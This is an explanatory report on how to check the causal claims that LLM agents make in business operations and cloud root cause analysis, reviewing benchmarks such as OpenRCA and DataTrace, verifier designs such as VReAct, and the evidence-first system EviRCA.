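# Checking the causal claims of LLM agents in business operations, and the records their decisions should carry

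## Agents in business operations and what it means to check a causal claim

An agent is a large language model that works in steps, calling software tools to read data or take actions. Companies use agents in operations, the daily work of keeping services, equipment and records in order. The agent usually starts from an alert or a ticket. It reads telemetry (the metrics, logs and request traces that running software emits) or business records such as orders and maintenance histories. It then states a finding and either recommends a step or carries it out. Much of this work is root cause analysis, which means tracing a failure back to the event that started it.

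The findings are therefore often causal. A causal claim states that one event or action produced, or will produce, another, such as "the new release slowed the search page" or "a restart will clear the queue". An agent can write such a sentence whether or not its data support it. *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making* (Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou, 2026), a review of the field, explains why the data are often inadequate. The evidence is scattered across logs, metrics, tickets, configuration histories and inventories, each with its own delays and errors, and the same symptom can have several root causes. The review adds that the harm from a mistake depends on what the decision is used for. A wrong diagnosis is usually recoverable if it only delays an engineer, but it can do serious damage if it triggers an automatic rollback.

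### How far companies let agents act

Only 18% of US firms used any kind of AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% weighted by employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper with nationally representative data. Finance is further along. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of the financial firms in its survey were adopting agents, with 29% in pilots and 23% beyond them.

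*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest look at how working agents operate. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of these systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Only 31 people answered the question about how they check outputs. Of them, 74% named human verification, 52% a language model acting as judge and 42% fixed rules. Two of the interviewed teams used agents to help keep online services running. One agent had read-only access and wrote bug reports for engineers. The other recommended actions, which engineers then carried out. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks and finished collecting data in November 2025, so the percentages describe early adopters at that time.

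Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from usage logs and used the company's model Claude to classify them. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. The sample covers one provider and is weighted heavily towards software engineering, and Claude could not see any review that happened later in a customer's own process.

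More recent figures on live changes come from the business press and consultancies, with weaker samples. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported VentureBeat's August survey of 140 self-selected respondents. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already allowed some low-risk production changes without human review, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future. The second figure was up from 20% in July, a large move for one month, but the two surveys drew on separate groups of volunteers. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covered a survey of 1,754 senior leaders by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics. It found that 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, while 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most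 or all of their agents. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported more caution, with every wholesale firm and 90% of retailers restricting agents to looking things up. These surveys asked different people different questions, so their figures can't be meaningfully averaged. In all three, many firms still rely on a person to catch the agent's mistakes.

There are good reasons to doubt that the person will check the agent's claim carefully. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who approve one prompt after another until they stop reading closely. Agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and agree more readily with an answer if they see it before forming their own. Their position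 paper draws on decades of research into automation and on early studies of agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also holds that nobody can approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk and reversibility of the action. An engineer making one of these decisions still needs evidence besides the agent's own account.

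### One claim in four parts

In this invented example, about 0.5% of checkout attempts at an online shop normally fail. Starting at 14:05 one day, the rate climbs to 6%. An agent investigates and reports that a configuration change at 14:02 caused the rise. The change had cut the time that checkout waits for a reply from the payment service from five seconds to one. The agent proposes to reverse it.

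The agent's single sentence contains four claims, and each needs different data.

1. **The events occurred.** The configuration history should contain the change, and the error metrics should contain the rise. Either can mislead. A change may sit in the history without ever reaching the servers, and a new logging rule can push up the error count while customers notice nothing.
2. **The cause came first.** Timestamps test this if they are fine enough. A dashboard that averages over five minutes cannot separate 14:02 from 14:05. The time of the first additional failure, and the time at which each server loaded the new setting, are better data.
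3. **A path connects them.** Request traces, which follow one customer's request from service to service, can show whether the failed checkouts ran through the code that uses the setting. Here they should break off after one second of waiting for the payment service.
4. **The errors would not have risen without the change.** No log can contain this, because it concerns what would have happened on the same afternoon under the old setting.

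The logs do show a correlation, since errors rose soon after the change. Suppose the shop had opened a sale at 14:00. Traffic doubled, and an engineer who saw the load climbing shortened the waiting time to free up connections. The same traffic overwhelmed the payment service, which now took ten seconds to reply. The sale is then a confounder, a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect and so can create a misleading correlation. The first three parts of the claim are still true, but the same requests would have failed under the old setting too, four seconds later, and reversing the change would only tie up more connections.

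Comparing servers comes closer to checking the fourth part. Suppose the new setting had reached only half of the servers by 14:15. If those servers fail on 6% of checkouts while the rest stay at 0.5%, the sale is unlikely to explain the failures, provided both halves receive the same kind of traffic. If both halves fail at 6%, the setting is probably not the cause, unless the servers that have it are also slowing the others, for instance by flooding the shared payment service with repeat requests.

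An intervention, in which someone deliberately sets the supposed cause and watches the effect, is stronger still. Engineers could restore the old setting on a few servers picked at random and see whether errors there fall relative to the rest. Because the choice is random, neither the sale nor anything else decides which servers get the old setting. Reversing the change everywhere at once is a worse test, since errors may fall afterwards because the sale ran out of stock.

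An agent that proposes reversing the change is also predicting that the reversal will fix the problem. Even if the change caused the errors, it may have left a backlog that a reversal does not clear, so a correct diagnosis can still lead to a useless action. Formal tests of cause and effect, such as those in the CIVeX system, address that prediction directly.

### Supported, correct and true

Asking whether an agent is right combines three separate questions: whether the recorded evidence supports the agent's claim, whether that evidence is correct, and whether the claim is true.

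To check whether a claim is supported, a reviewer follows the evidence chain, the linked records that lead from source data through each check to a conclusion. If the agent cites a change at 14:02, the configuration history must contain that change with that time. But the history may be wrong. If the configuration server's clock ran six minutes slow, the change really happened at 14:08, after the errors had begun. Provenance, the documented origin of data and what happened to it afterwards, helps catch this kind of fault because it identifies the machine that wrote the timestamp and any tool that later altered or averaged the data.

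An agent's causal claim can be false even when every record it read is accurate. In the sale scenario, the agent read only accurate records but never opened the marketing system that holds the sale calendar. An agent can also name the right cause without citing anything that supports it.

Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou make a related distinction between complete and sufficient traces. A trace is complete if it contains the evidence references, checks, tool calls and constraints that an auditor needs to reconstruct the decision. It is sufficient if those items show that the decision was supportable when the system made it. A complete trace can therefore expose a bad decision, such as one based on stale data. For the same reason, a finished decision record for the checkout case would need the evidence and checks as well as the agent's explanation.

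A verified inference is a conclusion released only after a checker has confirmed that recorded evidence supports it. It can still be false. If the checkout evidence covers the first three parts but not the fourth, the checker should release at most the claim that errors rose after the change, along a path that the change affects.

Time and money are limited, so someone has to decide which data to inspect and which claims to test. This is called attention allocation, and it is unrelated to the attention mechanism in a neural network. Looking up the configuration change takes one query, whereas testing the fourth part may take a trial on live servers while customers wait.

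### What counts as a checker

A checker is a component outside the agent that tests a claim and whose verdict the agent cannot override. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, spell out what that requires. Their starting point is ReAct, a common agent design in which one model alternates between writing a thought, calling a tool and reading the result. The same model picks the strategy and judges whether the result is good enough, and nothing outside the loop can reject its output. For Afoud and Wu, an act of verification has to meet four conditions:

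- **Externality.** The verdict comes from a component distinct from the one that produced the work. This can be ordinary program code, a separate call to the model with restricted input or, preferably, a different model.
- **Authority.** A controller, itself plain program code, enforces the verdict. The agent does not get to treat it as advice.
- **Pairing.** Each verifier inspects work at exactly one level, such as the original request, the plan or a single step, so a rejection shows where the fault arose.
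- **Bounded termination.** Each level allows a finite number of rejections. After the last one the system abstains, meaning that it declines to conclude, and names the level that failed.

A verifier can be a gate or a judge. A gate is fixed program logic that needs no model call and always gives the same verdict on the same input. A judge is a call to a model with one question that no gate can answer. In the checkout case, a gate can look up the change and compare two timestamps, but it may take a judge to decide whether an engineer's free-text note describes the same fault. A gate's verdicts are repeatable but can still be wrong, because it passes any error that its rule doesn't cover.

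Self-critique does not meet these conditions, because an agent that rereads its own report gets no outside verdict and can ignore whatever it finds. Afoud and Wu cite earlier work in which self-checking without external feedback lowered accuracy, and they had a similar problem. Their judges were separate calls to the same model that did the work. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, but the judge that reviewed plans rejected all five it saw for failing to do so.

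A confidence score such as "92% certain" has a different defect, which is that it doesn't point to any record someone could look up. Even if the agent is right in 92% of such cases, no one can tell from the score whether this is one of the other 8%.

Access permissions are external and binding, but they control what an agent may do, not whether its diagnosis is right. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) separates the decision to request an action from the authority to perform it, and has the component that runs the tools enforce that authority. That component would confirm that the agent may edit the checkout settings, but it would allow the reversal even if the diagnosis were wrong. Human approval can fail in a similar way, because an engineer who reads only the agent's summary can refuse the action but has not tested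 the claim.

The evidence that this kind of verification helps is thin so far. Afoud and Wu tested part of their design on five questions, each needing four linked look-ups, with a small model of 8 billion parameters. The plain ReAct agent answered none of the questions in ten runs. It kept calling tools until it reached a step limit or the model provider cut it off. A version with gates answered correctly in eight of ten runs and abstained in the other two. The ten runs were two passes through the same five questions, and the second pass exactly repeated the first, so the result amounts to four correct answers out of five. That version also had loop controls called guards. One of them refuses repeated tool calls, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that it alone may have prevented the endless searching. The pilot is fair evidence that program code that takes little compute can get an agent to stop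 for a stated reason. It does not separate the effect of verification from that of loop control, and none of the questions was causal.

In one failed run, the agent had to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where one Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly found Guadalajara in Mexico, but then settled on the wrong navigator, went from him to James Cook, and searched until its budget ran out. Each completed step passed its gates because its result was of the right type and appeared in a retrieved text. But the plan's third step treated the result of the second, a person, as if it were a region, and the pilot had no verifier for the links between steps. A causal claim can fail in the same way. Gates might confirm a configuration change at 14:02, a rise in errors at 14:05 and a path from the waiting-time setting to checkout,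 even though the change at 14:02 was to some other setting.

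## Diagnosing cloud failures: correct answers with unsupported causal explanations

The best measurements so far of how well agents support their causal claims come from root cause analysis of cloud software. Such software usually consists of microservices, small programs that call one another to serve a customer's request, so a fault in one often shows up as slow or failed replies in another. Researchers can break test copies of these systems on purpose, for example by overloading a processor or dropping network packets at a known minute. They record the telemetry and then ask an agent what went wrong. Unlike anyone investigating the checkout failures, they know the right answer because they set the cause themselves.

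### OpenRCA and its scores

Much of this work builds on *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 335 failures from three systems: 51 from a telecom database, 136 from a bank and 148 from an online market. For each failure, the agent gets the telemetry, a half-hour window and the number of faults in that window. It must then give some combination of the failed component, the reason and the starting time. An answer earns one point if every requested item matches the label, and zero otherwise. The starting time can be off by up to a minute. The agent's explanation does not affect the score.

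The prompt also lists every permitted component and reason, to avoid mismatches in wording, and this makes some questions easy to guess. Telecom failures have only five possible reasons, so when a question asks only for the reason, a random guess is right one time in five. On Market, Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, put the odds of guessing both component and reason at about 1 in 840. Chance can't explain many correct answers there, but an agent can still name a frequent cause of failure without checking whether the evidence supports it. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, cite audits in which simple rules, or guesses made without telemetry, scored highly on some public datasets.

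In early 2025 the best model on OpenRCA, Claude 3.5, solved 11.34% of the cases using RCA-agent, a purpose-built program in which one model directs the investigation and another writes and runs the analysis code. By August 2026, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reported in *From General Agents to RCA Experts* that Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, averaged 44.9% across the three systems when running GPT-5.5 with no special preparation. RCA-agent reached 31.8% with the same model. They then added OpsHarness, a layer that learns from engineers' feedback on earlier incidents in the same system. Scores rose to 72.7% on Telecom, 64.2% on Bank and 37.1% on Market, and another model, GLM-5.2, reached 42.9% on Market.

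These are large gains, but Huang and colleagues tested only on the last fifth of the cases, and 72.7% on Telecom is 8 out of 11 cases. The spread between systems also matters. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) point out in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that a score pooled over several applications doesn't show which of them a lead holds on.

Bi and colleagues made a newer comparison in October 2026 on 90 cases from eight public datasets, 26 of them from OpenRCA and its successor. They counted a case as solved if the agent's first answer named the faulty component, which is easier than OpenRCA's test. Three simple set-ups that left the model free to reason in its own way solved 65% to 77% of cases on average with three mid-priced models, and 74% to 87% with the better-performing ones. Five published agents designed for diagnosis solved 16% to 53% with the mid-priced models. The published agents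 fixed part of the search in advance, and this could hide the decisive evidence. One of them never saw the logs if the procedure it had selected contained no log step. (*EviRCA* (2026) takes another approach and has fixed code extract the evidence before a model reasons over it.)

In one of the 90 cases, an online shop's cart service could not reach its inventory service. The cart's log held 43 "connection refused" messages before the incident and 609 during it. The model named the inventory service and cited that log entry, which a reader can look up, but the citation did not affect the score.

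### Scoring the explanation

*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) uses the term "keyword luck" for correct answers without supporting evidence. Across its 400 cases, the benchmark also awards points for the key metrics, logs and traces that the agent's reasoning covers. Other benchmarks score the causal path itself.

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how the fault spread in each of its 500 cases. The reconstruction starts from the known fault and verifies its effects step by step until it reaches the symptom, whereas an agent in production has to work backwards from the symptom. Across 11 models, agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, and in 61.5% of cases they also connected it to the symptom by a verified path. So when agents named a correct service, their causal explanation was unsupported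 about one time in five. The 76.0% is also a lenient measure, because an agent that names several services gets credit if any one of them is right. Agents found the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, quote the first two figures as shares of agents, but in the original they are shares of cases. Their own study compares answers and explanations in more detail. They gave 500 failures in a ticket-booking test system to ten combinations of agent and model, which produced 5,000 runs. Each agent finished by naming the faulty service and drawing the path by which the fault had spread. Lu and colleagues scored the path once for the services on it and once for the directed links between them. Both scores are F1 scores, calculated as twice the number of correct items divided by the sum of the number the agent reported and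 the number in the reference path. If an agent reports four links and three of them are among the five in the reference path, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.67.

No combination of agent and model averaged more than 0.67 on links, even in runs where it had named the right service. The combination that reached this figure, the agent ThinkDepth.ai with Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.82 on services in the same runs. The agent named the right service in 90.0% of cases with Sonnet and 79.2% with a cheaper Qwen model. When it was right, though, it described the spread of the fault about equally well with either model, scoring 0.67 on links with Sonnet and 0.66 with Qwen.

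A high link score doesn't prove that the agent checked the links, because the agents drew their paths at the end of the investigation and did not have to back each link with a query. A low score may partly reflect links that the agent left out as obvious.

A path can also look sound when the diagnosis is wrong. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a map of how the system's parts depend on one another and a list of alerts that ordinary code had already extracted, so that they could study reasoning apart from the sifting of raw data. They ran 48,000 diagnoses across two datasets, including OpenRCA's Market, and counted a path as valid if every step followed a connection on the map, whether or not the fault had travelled that way. On Market, Llama 3.3 in a ReAct loop had a valid path among its top three answers in 73% of cases, but the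 right component and reason in only 1.7%. The models had 3 to 104 billion parameters and are far behind current ones, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The gap still matters to anyone designing a checker, because a false explanation can fit the system's layout perfectly.

None of these scores records which data the agent opened. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) measures this in data pipelines, the chains of steps that turn raw business records into reports. Pipeline faults often raise no error. In the paper's main example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because the payments in the total were converted using the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents correctly blame the exchange-rate table. One inspected the rates and the payments and traced the dependencies between them, while the other read only the dashboard figure and a build log and then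 guessed.

DataTrace separates supported correct answers from lucky guesses by evidence coverage, the share of objects on the reference path that the agent inspected. It counts a correct answer as a lucky guess if coverage is below one half. Averaged across seven proprietary models, agents found the root cause in 48% of tasks, and 18% of a model's correct answers were lucky guesses. OpenRCA 2.0 reports a similar figure of one in five, but it is based on the path an agent reported, whereas DataTrace's is based on the objects the agent opened.

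Coverage can understate or overstate how well an agent supported its diagnosis. DataTrace accepts only one evidence path per fault, so an agent that established the cause by another route may count as a guesser, as Kwok and colleagues acknowledge. An agent would also pass if it opened half of the right tables without understanding them.

### How the reasoning fails

Lu and colleagues examined all 154 runs in which ThinkDepth.ai named the wrong service, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen. They checked whether the agent had failed to gather evidence, misread it, or drawn conclusions without regard to it. The table gives the share of these runs that contained each of the main failures, and a run can contain more than one.

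| Failure | Sonnet | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed that one service affected another without examining the calls between them | 54% | 68% |
| Made no comparison with a healthy period before the incident | 26% | 52% |
| Did not check the resources or restarts of a specific service or machine | 34% | 64% |
| Did not check that the cause came before the symptom | 4% | 9% |
| Misread what a measurement meant, for example by confusing the calling and the called service | 86% | 62% |
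| Took the loudest anomaly for the cause | 42% | 33% |
| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
| Invented a cause outside the permitted set | 82% | 20% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite later conflicting evidence | 28% | 35% |

In terms of the checkout example, these agents rarely forgot the order of events, but more than half of the failed runs asserted a path that the agent had not tested. Code could catch that omission fairly easily, because the agent's query log shows whether it examined the calls. Misreadings are harder to catch because the agent has run the right query, and a checker has to understand the result to see the mistake.

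Riddell and colleagues list 16 reasoning failures. Some are general, such as citing alerts that don't exist or claiming a causal link that neither the alerts nor the system map supports. Others are specific to diagnosis, such as blaming the component that reports a symptom. The rest concern the agent's procedure, such as keeping a belief after a tool result contradicts it, or treating an imagined tool result as real. The researchers had GPT-5 look for these failures in 3,073 runs, and two of them reviewed 30 of its verdicts. *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, a summary by the same group at the University of Waterloo, reports that the procedural failures were most pronounced in smaller models working as agents. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, for instance, broke down in 87.3% of the runs that required it to plan first. In a ReAct loop, it explored the system map in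 only 23.4% of runs, so in the rest its account of how the fault spread was largely guesswork.

Lu and colleagues turned their own list into DiagGuard, a set of instructions and tools added to an existing agent. Before the first query, DiagGuard gives the agent a profile of the available data and has it check its approach against the known failures. When the agent drafts a verdict, DiagGuard makes it reconcile that verdict with the evidence it has gathered. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of dataset, agent and model, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Twelve of the 14 used the same 57 cases, so the smallest gain is two cases. The most reliable result comes from 400 other incidents, which Lu and colleagues ran five times. Accuracy there rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, and the cost per incident rose from $0.09 to $0.16.

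DiagGuard does not meet the conditions for a checker that Afoud and Wu set in VReAct, because the agent audits itself and no outside component can reject its verdict. Consistent with this, the share of runs with an untested link on the 57 cases fell only from 57.3% to 44.7%, and misinterpretations of measurements did not become significantly less common. DiagGuard improved the search for evidence more than the interpretation of it.

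### Evidence misread and evidence missing

An agent can fail because it misjudged the evidence or because there wasn't enough evidence to answer the question. Better reasoning helps only when the agent misjudged the evidence. If the evidence was insufficient, the company needs better data or an agent that abstains.

In July 2026, Gopal and Krishnan tried to separate reasoning errors from missing evidence, using 70 Market cases and an agent running on GPT-5.2. They gave a second agent the correct answer and had it search for a chain of evidence leading there. They recorded a reasoning gap if it found the necessary signal, and data ambiguity if the signal was in none of the sources it could reach. The first agent had got 130 items wrong, counting component, reason and time separately. The second agent found the necessary evidence for 120 of them (92%). Eight of the other ten concerned the reason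 for the failure. Two site reliability engineers, who also saw the correct answers, labelled a sample of 30 items and agreed with the second agent about as well as with each other.

In one of the reasoning gaps, the shipping service had failed under a heavy load of disk reads. The agent noticed the reads and described them as "very large", but dismissed shipping because the checkout service's trouble had started earlier. It blamed checkout, whose recorded read volume was about 155 times smaller.

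Gopal and Krishnan explain that the 8% is a lower bound. An agent that knows the answer can assemble a chain of evidence that would never have identified it to someone who didn't, and such cases count as reasoning gaps. However, missing evidence does not always mean that the telemetry was inadequate. In one of the ten cases, the anomaly filter used the wrong threshold for the machines concerned, so the split describes the evidence that reached the agent.

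Companies probably face a larger share of failures that can't be diagnosed from the available evidence than these benchmarks contain. Xu and colleagues discarded 77 of 412 candidate failures because the telemetry was missing, showed no cause, or pointed to a different cause from the label. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and dropped 56 because neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault. An operations team can't drop an incident for lack of evidence. The benchmarks also give an agent that abstains the same zero as one that answers wrongly, so an agent built to score well does best by always guessing.

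Gopal and Krishnan also found that their agent did worse when instructed to prefer whichever anomaly began first, though the rule sounds sensible. When they deleted only that rule and ran the agent on a second set of 78 Market cases, the share it solved rose from 14.1% to 24.4%. They suspect that the start of a window often still showed the effects of the previous test fault, in which case the first anomaly would not necessarily point to the cause. The result comes from a single run, and they report no significance test.

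### Whether the explanation matters when the answer is right

The most practical reason to care about the explanation is that someone has to choose a repair, and the name of the faulty service is rarely enough to do so. A service short of memory needs a different repair from one receiving corrupted packets. Huang and colleagues describe an incident at a large cloud provider in which an engineer saw a database's active sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database had not helped. The processor load in another container (an isolated unit in which a service runs) had jumped from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting that container ended the incident. This case involved a human engineer and a wrong diagnosis, not an agent that reached the right answer by luck. But the engineer treated a correlation as a cause, as agents also do when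 they give business advice, and testing whether the database was causing the symptom might have exposed the mistake before the repair.

Another reason is that an agent that guesses the most common cause does well only while failures resemble earlier ones, and its score on those doesn't show how it will do on unfamiliar ones. This argument is plausible, but it rests more on how guessing works than on direct measurement. The closest evidence is about the distance between the symptom and the faulty service. In Lu and colleagues' cases, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the Qwen model, found the faulty service 89.5% of the time when the symptom was two links away and 57.1% of the time when it was five links away. ThinkDepth.ai with Sonnet showed no such decline, so a stronger model may avoid the problem.

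A benchmark can classify an answer as a lucky guess only because its makers have a label for the correct answer. Nobody has that label during a real incident, so a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Anyone reading the diagnosis, whether during the incident or in a later audit, can only examine the evidence.

One reason to judge agents by outcomes alone is that some repairs are easy to test. In *Executable Ground Truth*, by C and Yashwanth, an agent reads logs and edits the faulty source file. A program then repeats the steps that produced the failure and checks whether it recurs. Three models with extended reasoning repaired all five incidents, and three without it repaired one each. Five incidents is a very small sample, but the method is sound because it intervenes on the supposed cause.

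Accuracy may also be a fair guide to the quality of explanations. When Kwok and colleagues used evidence coverage to select training examples, the share of correct answers with adequate evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6%, and accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. A company that picked the more accurate agent would also have picked the better-supported one. The comparison of Sonnet and Qwen limits this argument, since accuracy rose by almost 11 points with hardly any change in the links.

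A stronger objection is that demands for rigour can make agents less accurate. In Bi and colleagues' comparison, the agents with prescribed procedures did worst among the language-model methods. Gopal and Krishnan's agent solved 22 of the 78 Market cases after they removed its whole five-step procedure, up from 11, although the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. Both results count against dictating how an agent investigates, but not against examining its evidence afterwards. DiagGuard's gains suggest that some scrutiny of the draft verdict can raise accuracy.

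Outcome accuracy is enough when a company can reproduce the failure and test the repair without affecting customers. This is possible for many programming errors, but not for a payment service overloaded during a sale. Even a successful repair may not confirm the diagnosis, because restarting a server can clear errors without removing their cause.

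## EviRCA and a maintenance system: separating evidence search from conclusions

Anyone investigating the checkout failures has to choose which data to open and then judge what those data establish. Opening an irrelevant log wastes a few seconds, but never opening the sale calendar can ruin the diagnosis, and the investigator can't tell from the data already on the screen that it is missing. Accepting a false cause leads to the wrong repair. Attention allocation can therefore include many useless look-ups as long as it omits little relevant data, whereas verified inference should rarely accept a false cause, even if this means the checker often abstains.

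An agent in a ReAct loop uses one model to search for evidence and draw conclusions at the same time. Two systems from 2026, EviRCA for cloud failures and Condition Insight for industrial equipment, separate these tasks by having fixed code collect the evidence and a language model interpret it.

### A cheap screen followed by costly checks

Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, gives a simple mathematical model of the problem. A cheap, noisy screen scores K records, and someone then verifies at most B of them thoroughly. Three more quantities matter:

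- **p** is the share of records that are informative, meaning that verifying them would reduce uncertainty about the question.
- **J** is the quality of the screen. It measures how many bits of information a record's score carries, on average, about whether the record is informative. A useless screen has a J of zero.
- **I** is the number of bits that verifying one informative record contributes to the answer.

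The main result is an upper limit on the total reduction in uncertainty:

gain ≤ B × I × (p + 0.59 × √(J × K / B))

If engineers picked records at random, a share p of their checks would be useful. Screening can raise that share by at most the square-root term. Because of the square root, screening four times as many records can at most double this term. The proof starts from the fact that a selection based on the scores cannot carry more information about which records are informative than the scores do. It then uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to convert this limit on information into a limit on how far the share of useful checks can rise above p. The paper also shows that when the screen is weak, verifying the B records with the highest scores achieves the same square-root growth.

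Suppose that 1,000 metrics cover the period of the checkout failures, that ten of them would help determine the cause, and that engineers have time to examine ten. If they picked ten at random, they would find 0.1 informative metrics on average. The table compares two invented filters, each of which either flags a metric or doesn't.

| | Coarse filter | Sharper filter |
|---|---|---|
| Informative metrics flagged | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
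| Other metrics flagged | 90 of 990 | 12 of 990 |
| Chance that a flagged metric is informative | 8.2% | 40% |
| Informative metrics found in ten checks, on average | 0.8 | 4 |
| Informative metrics found by checking everything flagged | 8 | 8 |

The same ten checks find about five times as much after the more precise filter as after the other one. But checking the flagged metrics can't recover the two metrics that both filters left out.

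The formula gives an upper limit, which can be far above the figure in the table. For the coarse filter, where J is about 0.02 bits, the limit is 8.5 useful checks in ten, ten times the true figure, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast. For the case where each record bears on a separate question, You derives an exact answer by adding up the probabilities that each of the top B records is informative. Here that gives ten times 8.2%, or 0.8 useful checks.

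Running the coarse filter over 4,000 similar metrics would not help, because a flagged metric would still have an 8.2% chance of being informative. More screening helps only if it finds candidates that score higher than the previous best. If the scores follow a bell curve, the benefit grows slowly. Under You's formula for weak screens, raising K from 100 times B to 10,000 times B increases it by only about half. It grows much faster when a few records get extreme scores.

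The model assumes that records are independent, that every check costs the same, and that a check always reveals whether the record was informative. It also assumes that the screen's score helps predict whether a record is worth checking but not what the answer is, and that all screening comes before any verification. Real outages break most of these assumptions, since one fault disturbs many metrics at once and the first check often determines what to check next. You's paper lists sequential decisions, unequal costs and correlated evidence as open problems. A simulation with 10,000 records closely matched the exact formula, but it drew its scores from the model's own assumptions, so it tests the mathematics but not whether the model fits real investigations.

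### How EviRCA divides the work

*EviRCA* separates evidence search from conclusions on the OpenRCA benchmark. Its first stage is ordinary code, with no language model. The code works out the normal range of every metric over the whole day, then processes the half-hour window in four steps.

1. **Detect anomalies.** The code sorts metrics by shape, because a single test would misfire on some of them. It discards metrics that never move. A metric that always sits near its maximum cannot cross an upper threshold, so the code marks it as a blind spot. A metric that rests near zero has to rise by a minimum absolute amount, and the others have to leave their normal band. The excursion must be large and last for several consecutive samples.
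2. **Write evidence cards.** Each card covers one component and one type of resource, such as processor or memory. It gives the time the anomaly began, the metrics that show it and the possible reasons. Failed or slow calls in the traces also produce cards, as do bursts of telltale log messages.
3. **Move evidence to the right level.** A faulty server may show up only as slow replies from the programs running on it. If several programs on one server slow down together, the code adds a card for the server. If all the copies of one service show the same anomaly, a card for the service replaces theirs.
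4. **Fall back on weak leads.** If nothing crossed a threshold, the code passes on the nearest misses and labels them as such.

The model then gets the cards, the question and eight tools, seven for reading evidence and one for submitting the answer. It can retrieve one metric's values over time, the map of calls between services or a sample of log lines, but it cannot run code. It decides which component is the cause, which ones are victims and which of the possible reasons applies, but takes the starting time from the card.

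In one Telecom case, the model had to find the cause of a single failure between 04:00 and 04:30. The first stage produced six cards, two for databases with brief connection spikes at about 04:01 to 04:03, two for slow containers, and two for servers with high processor load. The success and speed of customers' requests did not worsen until 04:19, so the model dismissed the database spikes as too early. One container was replying 3.9 times more slowly than normal, and its processor load had been extreme since 04:19. Another container on the same server was healthy, which counted against a fault in the server. The model correctly identified the first container's processor as the cause.

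Someone has to write a short specification for each new system, listing its telemetry files, the programs that run on each server, and the possible reasons for an anomaly in each type of resource.

EviRCA's code ensures that every anomaly on a card comes from the telemetry. It does not check the thresholds or the specification, and no component tests the model's causal claim. In You's terms, EviRCA screens carefully but does not verify afterward, so its answers are not verified inferences.

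### What the separation gains

The table shows results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. RCA-agent writes code to explore the raw telemetry. Oracle Sampling makes a single model call on telemetry sampled only from metrics that engineers had selected as diagnostic.

| | EviRCA | RCA-agent | Oracle Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, cases solved | 52.2% | 17.6% | 12.5% |
| Telecom, cases solved | 62.7% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
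| Market, cases solved | 29.7% | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| All 335 cases | 43.9% | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| Tokens per case, by system | 48,000 to 102,000 | 1.2 to 1.5 million | not reported |
| Time per case, by system | 32 to 182 seconds | 577 to 685 seconds | not reported |

With a second model, Qwen3.7-Plus, EviRCA solved 40.6% and the better of the two rivals 15.2%.

EviRCA's threefold lead in accuracy depends partly on which model RCA-agent uses. RCA-agent did better when Gopal and Krishnan ran it with GPT-5.2, a stronger model, solving 28% of Bank, 29% of Telecom and 14% of Market cases, or about 22% overall. In the smaller tests by Huang and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.5 roughly matched EviRCA, so an agent that explores freely can reach the same accuracy, at least with a more capable model. The token savings are firmer evidence for EviRCA's design, because it used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens than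 RCA-agent with the same model.

*EviRCA* removed parts of its system one at a time to find out which mattered. On Telecom, accuracy fell by 45.1 percentage points without the traces and by 37.3 without the step that moves evidence to the right level. Server faults there show up little or not at all in the server's own metrics, so both parts are needed to find them. On Bank, removing the traces lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, and removing the logs lowered it by 1.5. The specification can include a paragraph of advice written by a person. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on Telecom, made no difference on Market, and slightly improved the result on Bank.

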